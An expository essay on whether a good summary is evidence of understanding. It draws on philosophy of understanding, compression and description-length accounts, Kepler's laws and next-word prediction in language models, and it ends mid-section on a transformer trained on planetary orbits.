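# Does a Good Summary Show Understanding? What Summaries by People and Machines Can and Cannot Prove

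## What it means to treat a summary as a sign of understanding

A summary is a shorter text that keeps what matters most in a longer source. Computer scientists define summarization in much the same way, as condensing documents or recordings into shorter versions that keep the most important information (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, 2026). Understanding is harder to define. Philosophers usually start from the idea that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. People who understand a subject in this way can explain, predict and handle new cases.

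Nobody can observe understanding directly. A summary is easy to request and quick to read, so people who need to judge understanding often use a summary as a proxy for it.

School standards treat summarizing as a sign of understanding. Teachers have used Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, since 1956. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) lists "Summarizing" among the seven processes in the category "Understand". The American reading standards in the Utah Education Network's *K-12 Core Curriculum* ask students to find a text's central ideas and summarize the details that support them. In England's reading test at the end of primary school, summarizing main ideas is one of eight parts of comprehension and is worth 3 of the 50 marks, according to the Standards and Testing Agency's *Key stage 2 English reading test mark schemes* (2025). Pupils earn those marks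 without writing a summary. For one question, they find two signs in a story that a strange object might be a machine, and for another, they put four events in order. Markers can score such answers consistently, but the answers are a proxy for summarizing, which is itself a proxy for understanding.

Examiners of adults do ask for the summary itself. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* describes an English test that universities and immigration authorities accept, which includes a task called "Summarize Written Text". Software scores the answer, and a human expert reviews its content. According to *Score Weightage*, an unofficial copy of the marking scheme, candidates must write the summary as one sentence of 5 to 75 words, and the content marks represent levels of comprehension. A candidate who mostly repeats excerpts shows "basic comprehension", and a zero means no comprehension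 of the source.

AI researchers have taken up the same practice. A large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can summarize a document on request. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) from United Nations reports in six languages. They removed each report's own summary, had a model write a new one, and compared the two. They present this task, together with translation, as a test of "holistic document comprehension". The twelve models they tested were good at finding single facts but weaker on longer units of text, and often wrote smooth prose that departed from the facts in the source. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) discusses whether such systems understand their input at all, and how anyone could tell.

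### Three claims about summaries

A teacher who takes a pupil's summary as a sign of understanding may be relying on any of three claims, and an argument against one may not weaken the others.

Krathwohl's list implies that summarizing is part of understanding, and some psychology supports this. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026), a study of how language models handle long documents, cites Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk's 1978 theory for the view that readers understand a text by organizing its details into a larger structure. A reader who has built that structure has already done much of what summarizing requires. But Krathwohl lists six other processes under "Understand", including inferring, comparing and explaining, and a pupil might summarize a chapter well and fail at all of them.

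Philosophers also disagree about whether people must be able to put what they understand into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to articulate reasons. It would be odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they could not explain it or describe how its elements depend on one another. Stephen Grimm holds that people can understand something without being able to articulate it. On his view, a mechanic who can repair any engine may understand engines very well, even if he writes a hopeless account of how they work.

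If nobody could write a good summary without understanding the source, a good summary would prove understanding. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that summarizing requires understanding, and the philosopher Alison Hills supplies something close to one. A person can accept, on someone else's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe assistance to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two halves of that sentence relate. The same person could repeat the sentence to someone else, and it would be a fair one-line summary of the argument.

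A good summary is evidence of understanding when those who understand a text produce good summaries more often than those who do not. Individual exceptions do not disprove this. The strength of the evidence may differ a great deal between a classroom and a test of software.

### Constituting understanding and indicating it

Behind these claims lies a distinction between a performance that constitutes understanding, so that to perform well simply is to understand, and a performance that only indicates it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, explain the difference with two imaginary computer programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula,

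d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. For three seconds, with g at 9.8 metres per second squared, the answer is 44.1 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so a real object falls somewhat less far, and EQUATION can miss where LOOK-UP has a real measurement to return. On an imaginary test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

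Two scientists can accept these scores and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better, because they disagree about what understanding is. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on tests is at least part of understanding, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks the scores are indirect evidence of something inside the program, and picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, a relationship that is implicit at best in LOOK-UP's table.

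Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding depends on what is inside a system. Freeborn (2026) gives a recent version in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On this version, a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current AI systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

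Model-based accounts are hard to apply because researchers have few reliable ways to find out what model a system contains. Good output is an uncertain guide to the model behind it. Chen and colleagues describe a system that learned from taxi routes and predicted routes well, although the map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. The accounts also face a problem of principle, because containing the right model does not seem to be enough for understanding. A person whose brain somehow encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but who kept misapplying it, would hardly count as understanding the law.

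That second problem is one motive for ability-based accounts, which hold that understanding consists in what a system can do. These accounts need not say that LOOK-UP understands, because the relevant ability can include handling new inputs. If its table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP cannot return the distance after 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. However, it is hard to infer a general ability from a finite set of observed answers. EQUATION's success with objects in a vacuum might show that it understands falling objects in general, or only objects falling in a vacuum.

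On a model-based account, a summary can only be indirect evidence of understanding, because the summary is an output and understanding is internal. On an ability-based account, summarizing well could in principle be part of understanding. But philosophers usually name broader abilities, such as making predictions, solving problems and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and one summary of one text is at most a sample of these. On either account, then, the claim to test in practice is that a good summary is evidence of understanding.

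It also matters what the summarizer is supposed to have understood, and Chen and colleagues recommend naming it each time. A reader of a medical trial report may understand what the researchers did and found without understanding why the drug works.

### What counts as a good summary

An invented report of a drug trial, five sentences long, will serve to introduce the remaining terms.

> Researchers gave 600 adults with migraine either a new drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Patients on the drug had four fewer headache days a month than patients on the placebo. Side effects were mild, mostly nausea in the first week. Patients over 65 did not benefit.

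Here are three summaries of it:

- **Good:** "The drug reduced headaches in a twelve-week trial, though not in patients over 65."
- **Exception dropped:** "The drug reduced headaches in a twelve-week trial, with only mild side effects."
- **Exception reversed:** "The drug reduced headaches in a twelve-week trial, above all in patients over 65."

All three are forms of compression, which means describing something in fewer symbols. Compression is lossless if a reader can recover the whole original from the shorter version, as with a zip file, and lossy if not. Summaries are lossy. Nobody could work out from the good summary that the trial had 600 patients or that some of them felt sick. Summarizing well requires choosing what to leave out, which is one reason some philosophers define understanding itself as a kind of compression.

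Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. The summary that reverses the exception is unfaithful because the report contradicts it, but the one that drops the exception is faithful. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tells raters that a summary sentence can leave out details and still be factually consistent with its source. But a 70-year-old who relied on the summary without the exception would take a drug that does nothing for people of that age.

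The shortened version lacks coverage, the degree to which a summary includes what matters in its source. Researchers often measure coverage with ratings. *TrueBrief* (2026) uses a five-point scale for completeness, where 2 means the summary misses several important details and 5 means it captures all the key points. A rater who merely counted points might score the version without the exception fairly high because it leaves out only one finding, even though that finding is the most important one in the report for an older patient.

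A strict test of faithfulness can also penalize a writer who understands. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats any information not grounded in the source document as unfaithful, which would include a true and helpful remark about how doctors usually treat migraine. Liu and colleagues object that this standard is unfair to human writers, who more often add outside facts to give context, whereas language models more often invent what they add.

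How well a summary reads has little to do with its faithfulness or coverage. Liu and colleagues had people rate human summaries and those of five language models from early 2026 on separate five-point scales. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while those by the GPT and Claude models scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. A judge who gives only one overall verdict can easily mistake that coherence for a better understanding of the content.

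*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy exact pieces of the source, from abstractive ones, which contain new words and phrases. Copying the third and fifth sentences of the drug report gives an extractive summary that includes the main result and the exception. A program following the rule "copy the middle sentence and the last one" would produce the same summary without understanding anything about drugs or patients. An abstractive summary is harder to produce by rule, but new wording doesn't guarantee understanding either. The good summary and the reversed one differ by two words, so software that scores summaries by the words they share with a reference text would give them nearly the same score.

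### How much a good summary proves

How strongly a good summary indicates understanding depends on how often people who understand a source write a good summary of it, and how often people who do not understand it also write one. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. The odds that a writer understands the source, after reading a good summary, are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

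Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 people read the drug report and 50 of them understand it. Suppose also that 90% of those who understand it would write the good summary, and so would 10% of those who do not. That makes 45 good summaries from the first group and 5 from the second. The likelihood ratio is 9, and a good summary raises the probability that its writer understood the report from 50% to 90%.

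Suppose now that 60% of the people who do not understand the report also write the good summary, perhaps because they have learned to copy the result and the last sentence. People who understand still write 45 good summaries, but people who do not now write 30. The ratio falls to 1.5, and a good summary raises the probability of understanding from 50% to only 60%. The same summary, word for word, is now weaker evidence because more people write it without understanding. A poor summary is still quite informative. Only 5 of the 25 people who write one understand the report, so it lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

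If summarizing requires understanding, the second figure is zero. For a good summary to be evidence of understanding, the first figure only has to be higher than the second.

Both figures can change even when the task stays the same. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The same could happen to summaries if schools drilled pupils in writing them or companies trained models to score well on them. The figures may also differ between people and machines. A high mark in the American bar exam is reasonable evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because graduates who pass usually have other relevant knowledge and experience. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored within the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues point out that its score doesn't reflect any experience of legal practice and may not reflect the general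 ability that the exam measures in people. The next eight cases, two from philosophy, one from schools and five from tests of AI systems, all concern what changes these two figures.

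## A memorized logic proof: the argument that to understand is to compress

If understanding is a kind of compression, it has much in common with summarizing, since both fit a lot of information into a small space. The idea has long attracted mathematicians and computer scientists, including Gregory Chaitin, who put it as "comprehension is compression". According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld first brought this notion of compression explicitly into the study of understanding, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019).

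Wilkenfeld's main example is a true story from graduate school. A student in the year below memorized an entire soundness proof so that he could work as fast as possible in a logic exam. A soundness proof shows that the rules of a logical system never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The student could write out the whole proof, but if he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost.

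An experienced logician does not have the proof memorized, and would probably word it differently each time she wrote it out. She remembers that it works by induction on the length of a derivation. If each rule yields only truths when applied to truths, then no derivation of any length can introduce a falsehood. She also remembers the rules and what makes each type of sentence true. For example, one rule permits the step from "P and Q" to "P". If "P and Q" is true, both its parts are true, so P is true and the rule is safe. She can check the other rules in the same way, so she doesn't need to memorize the steps.

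The logician would get stuck too if she forgot the rules or how induction works. But she produces far more from what she remembers than the student does. Wilkenfeld makes a similar point about students who cram for a mid-term. They may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that their teacher could not, and for an hour or so they might even state more facts about logic than he could, so a test that only counted correct facts would rank them above him.

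### The definition and its clauses

Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

To generate information, a person needs both her own stored representation and her own process for working things out from it. Someone who only knows whom to ask has neither, so on this account she does not understand the subject.

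Which information is useful depends on the context. The fonts in a logic textbook are information about the book, but nobody assessing a logic student cares about them. The definition concerns useful kinds of information, so a person who can produce more proofs understands logic better even if nobody needs those particular proofs today. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant. Context also affects how much understanding is enough. A student may understand logic well enough to pass a course but not well enough to run a logic program.

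Some philosophers think that chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning objects supposedly released, understood combustion to some degree. If their arguments proved convincing, Wilkenfeld would drop the requirement that the representation be accurate. He would still need a limit on how much falsehood it generates, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. Without that limit, a person who believed one short contradiction would have a tiny representation that generated every truth.

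### Description length

The word "smaller" needs a measure, and Wilkenfeld takes one from statistics. Take a sequence of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1. Writing it out costs 1,000 bits, one for each digit. The rule "start with 0 and alternate" might cost 40 bits. Now suppose the sequence departs from the rule in ten places. Each exception costs about 10 bits, because 10 bits can pick out any one of 1,024 positions, and there is no need to state the digit itself when it can only be the other one. The total is

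40 + (10 × 10) = 140 bits

which is about a seventh of the original. The rule is worth having only while exceptions are rare. With 96 of them, the total would be back at 1,000.

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the general form. The best hypothesis H for a set of data D is the one that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to state the data with its help. A very simple hypothesis leaves many errors to list, and a very complicated one is itself long. Grünwald's examples include a table of heights and falling times. It becomes much shorter if one stores a formula, the heights, and the small differences between the predicted times and the measured ones. By this measure EQUATION, the imaginary program that calculates how far an object falls, has a more compact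 description of falling objects than LOOK-UP, at least once LOOK-UP's table is long.

Some data cannot be compressed. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats "0001" and can be generated by a single line of code. Another comes from tossing a fair coin and almost certainly cannot be compressed at all. A third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

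It would be very difficult to apply this measure to a person. The length of a description depends on the language used, which matters little for long sequences but can matter a lot for short ones. No program can find the shortest description of every set of data, and no one knows how a logician's brain encodes a proof. Wilkenfeld suggests that researchers could in principle use compression to measure understanding, but for now they have to rely on judgment to compare the student with the logician.

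### Objections to the account

Not every compression seems to improve understanding. If part of the proof contained a run of similar symbols, the student could learn a quick rule for that run and memorize the rest as before. He would then store less and produce just as much, so under the definition he would understand the proof slightly better. Wilkenfeld replies that the account concerns compressions that people would actually use, and that it would be extremely surprising if anyone encoded a proof this way. This is his weakest reply, because students often use mnemonics, which can greatly reduce how much they have to memorize without having anything to do with the subject. Queloz and Beckmann avoid the problem by treating compression as a by-product of understanding, its "shadow".

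Wilkenfeld does better with an objection about his six-year-old daughter. She understands why he was late from work (his meeting ran long), yet there seems to be nothing in that single fact for her to unpack. Wilkenfeld answers that the definition only ranks people by how well they understand something. His spouse, who has also been stuck in meetings, can work out what might have prolonged this one and how he probably felt about it, so she understands his lateness better. His daughter can still understand it a little. The reply works, but it means the definition alone can't settle whether somebody understands something, because the threshold has to come from the context.

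People with excellent memories can still meet the definition, even if they have no need to compress anything, because it requires a compact representation but allows a bulky one alongside it. Wilkenfeld, for example, knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart and can also derive it by repeated addition. The student's problem was that he had only the memorized text.

Some scientists cannot get their results without a computer. Wilkenfeld replies that they usually know what kind of result to expect and understand the theory well enough to use the machine. They can also remember the results later and reason from them. If a scientist's computer froze, we would not say she had stopped understanding her subject. Someone who knew only which button to press would understand very little of it. This reply also succeeds, because it credits people with the part of the work they can do themselves.

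One commentator suggested that compression adds nothing to the account, because "useful knowledge" would serve just as well. Wilkenfeld replies that a person can have useful knowledge without being able to extend it, whereas understanding involves applying what one has to new cases. He adds that it would be odd to treat someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory as equal to someone who can produce whole new proofs, and concludes that the ratio between what people store and what they can produce must matter. This shows that the amount people can produce matters, but not that the size of their store does. Suppose two people can prove the same theorems, one from ten remembered facts and the other from fifty. Wilkenfeld's view implies that the first understands better, but his example doesn't support that claim.

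The larger store of facts may still matter. If the other forty facts follow from the ten, storing all fifty may be a sign that the second person failed to notice how they are connected.

### Connections and unification

Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, combines compression with connections. He models the content of a person's understanding as a graph, a set of points joined by links, which the person must be able to process and manipulate. The links can stand for causes, logical relations or distances. He cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Georgi Gardiner about two robots, Alpha and Beta, that store the same facts. Alpha keeps them as a list, while Beta also stores links between them. Gardiner argues that Beta is in the better position, because no number of facts added to Alpha's list could replace the links.

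Graphs can be compressed in the same way as the alternating digits. A graph might have four points, a, b, c and d, with links between a and b, b and c, a and c, and c and d. Instead of listing the four links, we can give the rule that every point is linked to every other, with two exceptions, a to d and b to d. The saving is slight here but can be large in a big graph.

Morales Carbonell does not think that more compression always means more understanding. A highly compressed graph may be less efficient for a given task, and how well connected a graph is may sometimes matter more than how small it is. This makes his version more plausible than Wilkenfeld's in the case of the two people, one with ten facts and the other with fifty. But he offers it as a model of what understanding contains, not a full theory of when someone understands.

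The idea that understanding means explaining more with less is older than either account. Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Before the kinetic theory of gases, physicists had to accept as separate facts how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat they absorb. In the kinetic theory, all three follow from the fact that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws also explain the orbits of planets and the fall of objects near the ground.

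Friedman saw that it would be too easy to reduce the number of laws by joining them with "and". Four laws in one sentence are still four laws, because we could have separate grounds for accepting each. A candidate in Pearson's English test, who has to summarize a passage in one sentence, can likewise join three clauses copied from the passage. The result is short, but it doesn't show that the candidate has seen how the points are related.

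Friedman's version had technical problems, and Philip Kitcher developed a different one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Kitcher held that science advances understanding by deriving many different phenomena with the same few patterns of argument. Critics replied that we can't tell from economy what explains what. An astronomer can use the laws of mechanics to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both derivations use the same pattern, but we ordinarily think that only the first explains anything.

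Wilkenfeld accepts the central insight of these theories and adds that people must be able to use the representation. The proof that the student memorized was for a system with only one connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both" and can replace all the usual ones. "Not P", for instance, becomes "not both P and P". Such a system is more unified than one with separate symbols for "not", "and" and "or", but most people find it harder to follow. Wilkenfeld says that for most of us, working with it takes brute memorization.

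### From a compact representation to a written summary

A one-sentence summary of the soundness proof might read, "Each rule leads only from truths to truths, so by induction no derivation from true premises ends in a falsehood." The logician could write that sentence, and so could the student if he had memorized it along with the proof. Their summaries would be identical, even though only the logician could rebuild the proof from the sentence. On Wilkenfeld's account, understanding requires both a compact representation and the ability to unpack it, and the written sentence is at most the representation.

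Mathematics is an extreme example of how little a short statement shows about whether its writer can unpack it. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured the definitions and theorems in MathLib, a large library of mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean. Each item refers to other items, which refer to others, down to primitive terms. As written, items are about equally long however many layers lie beneath them. With every reference expanded, their length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. Nobody could memorize that, which fits Wilkenfeld's view that mathematicians work from compact representations. But someone who could not expand even one layer can still copy out the short version.

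Summaries also lose information, whereas a reader can recover all 1,000 alternating digits from their 140-bit description. Morales Carbonell points out that earlier work on understanding did not distinguish compression from summarization, which keeps only the features that matter for some purpose. The writer may still remember what the summary leaves out, so a summary can understate its author's understanding as well as overstate it.

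Wilkenfeld's account gives no reason to expect that everyone who has a compact representation can write it down. Someone like Grimm's inarticulate mechanic could have one and still find it very hard to put into words.

An examiner can learn more by asking the author to unpack the summary, as people often do in conversation. Queloz and Beckmann argue that we look for understanding in others because it is an efficient sign of whom to trust and learn from, and that people therefore need to be able to demonstrate it quickly as they talk. To answer a follow-up question, the author has to show an ability that the written summary leaves out. Researchers have tested language models in a similar way by asking them to define a concept and then use it.

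Some made-up figures show how much a follow-up question can add. In the earlier case, 45 people who understand the migraine report and 30 who do not all write a good summary, so a good summary alone puts the probability of understanding at 60%. An examiner asks all 75, "What would the trial probably have found if every patient had been over 65?" The report does not say, but it implies that patients on the drug would have had about as many headache days as patients on the placebo. Suppose 80% of those who understand the report and 10% of those who do not answer correctly. That gives 36 correct answers from the first group and 3 from the second. A correct answer therefore raises the probability of understanding to 92%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 25%.

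The gain depends on the question. Asking how many patients took part would mostly test memory, and the student who memorized his proof would do better than the logician on such questions. A predictable question is not much better. If 60% of the people who do not understand had learned the right answer in advance, a correct answer would raise the probability of understanding to only 67%. Wilkenfeld has a related worry about his own earlier theory, which tied understanding to being able to manipulate a representation, for example by correcting small mistakes in a proof. He objects that someone could do this by rote, using a memorized set of instructions even longer than the proof.

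So the examiner should ask about something the author has had no occasion to memorize. For the soundness proof, she could add a new rule that permits the step from "P" to "P and Q", and ask whether the system is still sound. The logician would see that it isn't, because the new rule leads from a truth to a falsehood when P is true and Q is false. The student would find nothing about the new rule in the text he had memorized.

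A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Wilkenfeld allows that a person might understand the soundness proof and still be unable to adapt it to a different logic. Before concluding that the author does not understand the proof, the examiner could ask a question closer to it, such as why it is safe to go from "P and Q" to "P".

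## Kepler's laws and a shorthand copy: which compressions show understanding

The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about two decades recording where the planets appeared in the sky. Johannes Kepler, his successor as Imperial Mathematician, reduced those records to three laws. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. A line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The farther a planet is from the Sun, the longer it takes to complete an orbit.

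Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with an imaginary stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. Her copy is much shorter, but she has learned nothing about planets. Since Kepler and the stenographer both compressed the same records, something other than compression must explain why only Kepler came to understand the heavens better.

Kepler and the stenographer differ partly in how they worked. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes how Kepler checked his geometry against Brahe's observations, used the discrepancies to revise his assumptions, and found that an ellipse described the motion of Mars most accurately. If Brahe had written down a wrong position for Mars, Kepler could notice that it lay off the orbit, but the stenographer, who has no such check, would copy it.

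### From a mental model to a shorter description

According to Queloz and Beckmann, Kepler had a mental model of planetary motion, an inner representation that mirrors how the parts of a subject are related. A person with such a model can predict things she has not yet observed. She doesn't need to store what she can predict, so her understanding makes compression possible.

Their everyday example is a weather record. Recording whether it rained in each hour of a day takes 24 symbols. Someone who discovers that a cold front brings six hours of rain can instead record the hour the rain began and any exceptions to the rule. Five bits are enough to specify the hour.

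Information theory makes the link between prediction and compression exact. If a model gives an outcome the probability p, recording that outcome takes

−log₂ p bits

An outcome with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to record, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and a certain outcome takes none. A model that gives high probabilities to what happens therefore shortens the record.

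A model also takes up space. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people form mental models in pursuit of the M that minimizes

L(D_future | M) + λ × L(M)

This is the description length that Wilkenfeld borrowed from statistics, but applied to future observations and with a weight, λ, on the model's length, L(M). A physicist looking for a single law might set λ high, and an ethnographer interested in what is particular to one culture might set it low.

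People can't check a model against the future, so they have to check it against past observations. A model may fit these through coincidences that will not recur. A high λ reduces this risk by heavily penalizing long lists of special cases.

Some invented numbers show how the objective works. Suppose next year's planetary records would take 8,000 bits to write out in full.

| Method | Length of the model | Length of next year's records, given the model | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 0.01 |
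|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Shorthand | 300 | 5,000 | 5,300 | 5,003 |
| Kepler's laws | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,005 |
| Large neural network | 10,000 | 800 | 10,800 | 900 |

Kepler's laws do best when a model's length counts fully against it, but the neural network does best when length hardly counts, because its predictions are slightly more accurate. Queloz and Beckmann would call the network's understanding "opaque", since the network predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to state or teach.

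The stenographer's shorthand also beats having no model at all, because next year's records will contain the same recurring terms. The objective alone therefore shows only that Kepler's compression was better than hers. To say that she doesn't understand planets, we also need the condition in Queloz and Beckmann's definition that the model must capture the structure of the subject itself.

They also hold that understanding comes in degrees, and that it is deeper when the model is more compressed, predicts more accurately and covers more kinds of data. Kepler could predict where Venus would be but could not explain why planets moved as they did. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained Kepler's three laws and also covered moons, comets and tides.

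This grading does not fit well with their claim that compression is only the "shadow" of understanding. The metaphor works for the data, because a good model lets someone describe them more briefly. But if a shorter model counts as deeper understanding even when it predicts no better, compression is part of what they mean by depth, and their view is closer to Wilkenfeld's than the metaphor suggests.

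### Why people favour short principles

Limits on memory explain why people can't use a model as large as a modern neural network, but not why they want something as short as three laws, since a person could remember a fairly untidy model. Queloz and Beckmann think the rest of the explanation is social.

A patient deciding whether to trust a doctor could study her record, but that would take a long time, and the record might contain only routine cases. Asking her to explain the diagnosis is quicker. A doctor who relied on a thousand separate hunches might be excellent, but she would struggle to earn a new patient's trust in one appointment. So people who need others' trust have a reason to organize what they know into a few principles they can state.

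Teaching creates a similar pressure, because a teacher has to pass on her mental model through speech, which is slow. She can explain Kepler's laws in a lesson, and her students can then work out planetary positions she never mentioned. Reading Brahe's catalogue aloud would take too long and would not help them much.

This is a good argument for treating compression as a core competence in people. It implies that people shape their understanding so that they can give a short account of a subject, which makes that ability more than a convenient thing to test. Queloz and Beckmann offer it as a hypothesis about why we have the concept of understanding, and support it mainly by argument rather than experiment.

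The same pressures also reward people who merely memorize a few well-chosen principles, as the logic student memorized his proof.

Queloz and Beckmann list five signs of understanding, and a short summary of Kepler's laws would show at most one of them, the ability to explain something concisely from its principles. Another is accurate prediction, such as saying where Venus will be next month. People who understand also succeed on hard, unfamiliar cases, such as the orbit of a newly discovered planet, and can answer questions about what would happen if conditions were different. For example, someone who understands Kepler's third law can work out that a planet at four times the Earth's distance from the Sun would take eight years to go round it.

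The last sign is that their mistakes follow a pattern, while a guesser's do not. Kepler's laws ignore the planets' pull on one another, so a person who relies on them will be slightly wrong wherever that pull is noticeable.

Queloz and Beckmann say that these signs are fallible, but that it is hard, "at least for human agents", to show all of them consistently without a mental model. The qualification matters for tests of AI because a language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, while people find it hard to memorize enough text to imitate understanding across many questions.

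### Predicting the next word

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that a language model trained to predict the next word must learn to compress its training text, and that good enough compression leads to understanding. In his view, text is a "projection of the world" (quoted in Queloz and Beckmann), so a model would have to discover the rules of the world that produced the text to predict it very well.

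His example is a detective story in which the next word is the murderer's name. Someone who had noticed only that butlers are often guilty in such stories could guess, but to predict the name reliably, a reader has to work out who was lying and who had a motive.

Prediction and compression are mathematically connected. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the connection for language models using arithmetic coding, a method that uses a model's predictions to compress data.

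Suppose a text begins "Planets sweep out" and the next two words are "equal areas". The coder divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible next words in proportion to their predicted probabilities. If the model gives "equal" a probability of one quarter, that word might get the numbers from 0 to 0.25. The coder then divides this range in the same way among the words that could follow "equal". If "areas" has a probability of one half, it might get the upper half of the range, from 0.125 to 0.25.

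In binary, every number in that range begins with 001 after the point, so the three bits 001 are enough to identify both words. The total matches the formula for surprise, which gives 2 bits for a probability of one quarter and 1 bit for a probability of one half. In practice the coder may need an extra bit or two for the whole file, which hardly matters in a long text.

To recover the text, the decoder runs the same model and divides the numbers the same way. It finds that 001 falls in the range for "equal", gives that word to the model, divides the range again, and finds "areas". The decoded text matches the original exactly, even though the model predicted neither word with confidence.

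A worse model would produce a longer file. If it gave each of the two words a probability of 1 in 1,024, they would take 20 bits instead of 3. For a whole text, the length is about

−log₂ p(word 1) − log₂ p(word 2 | word 1) − …

which is also, up to a choice of units, the error that language models learn to reduce in training. So when engineers train a model to predict text, they are also training it to compress text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) adds that, with arithmetic coding, how far a text shrinks depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are.

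An ordinary file compressor can also be used to predict text, by adding each possible next letter separately and measuring how much longer the compressed file becomes. If "e" adds 2 bits and "q" adds 6, the compressor in effect treats "e" as 16 times as probable as "q", because each extra bit halves the probability. Delétang and colleagues used a standard compressor in this way to generate new data, though the results were noisy.

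The three-bit file is useless to anyone who doesn't have the model, and its length doesn't include the model's size, the L(M) in Queloz and Beckmann's objective. The saving is still large if the same model is used to compress enough text. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* compares tens of terabytes of training data with a finished model measured in gigabytes. The model alone is a lossy compression because it can't reproduce most of its training text word for word. Lossless compression also requires storing the bits that correct its predictions.

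In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang took this loss as a reason for doubt and compared a language model to a "blurry JPEG" of the web. He argued that models can't store the exact words and have to fill the gaps, which makes them seem original and seem to understand without any real ability to reason. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that compression may be how models form the representations that guide their behaviour. A system can both compress and represent, but the reply doesn't show that any particular model represents the world and not only the text.

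Some evidence links compression to real learning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to handle new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls around then, as if it had replaced a long list of examples with a short rule. We would expect the same change in the student from the logic exam if he stopped relying on his memorized proof and worked out why each step follows.

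### What a file compressor has learned

A zip program compresses a text without understanding it, which seems to be a counterexample to any close link between compression and understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that even this program has picked up some structure. It finds repeated strings and symbols that occur more often than others, which is why Delétang and colleagues could use a compressor to make crude predictions. The program responds to these patterns but not to what the file is about.

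Likewise, the stenographer's abbreviations would work on any text with the same notation, but they would not help her find Venus in the sky. Queloz and Beckmann think we should ask which structure a compression captures.

The reply succeeds, but it makes compression much weaker evidence of understanding. If every compressor captures some structure, we learn little from the fact that a person or program has compressed a text until we know which structure they captured. The same is true of summaries. Someone who knew nothing about medicine could sensibly cut the migraine report's sentence about patients and doctors not knowing who took the drug, because most trial reports contain a similar sentence. The cut would show only that they were familiar with trial reports.

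Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this question on planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

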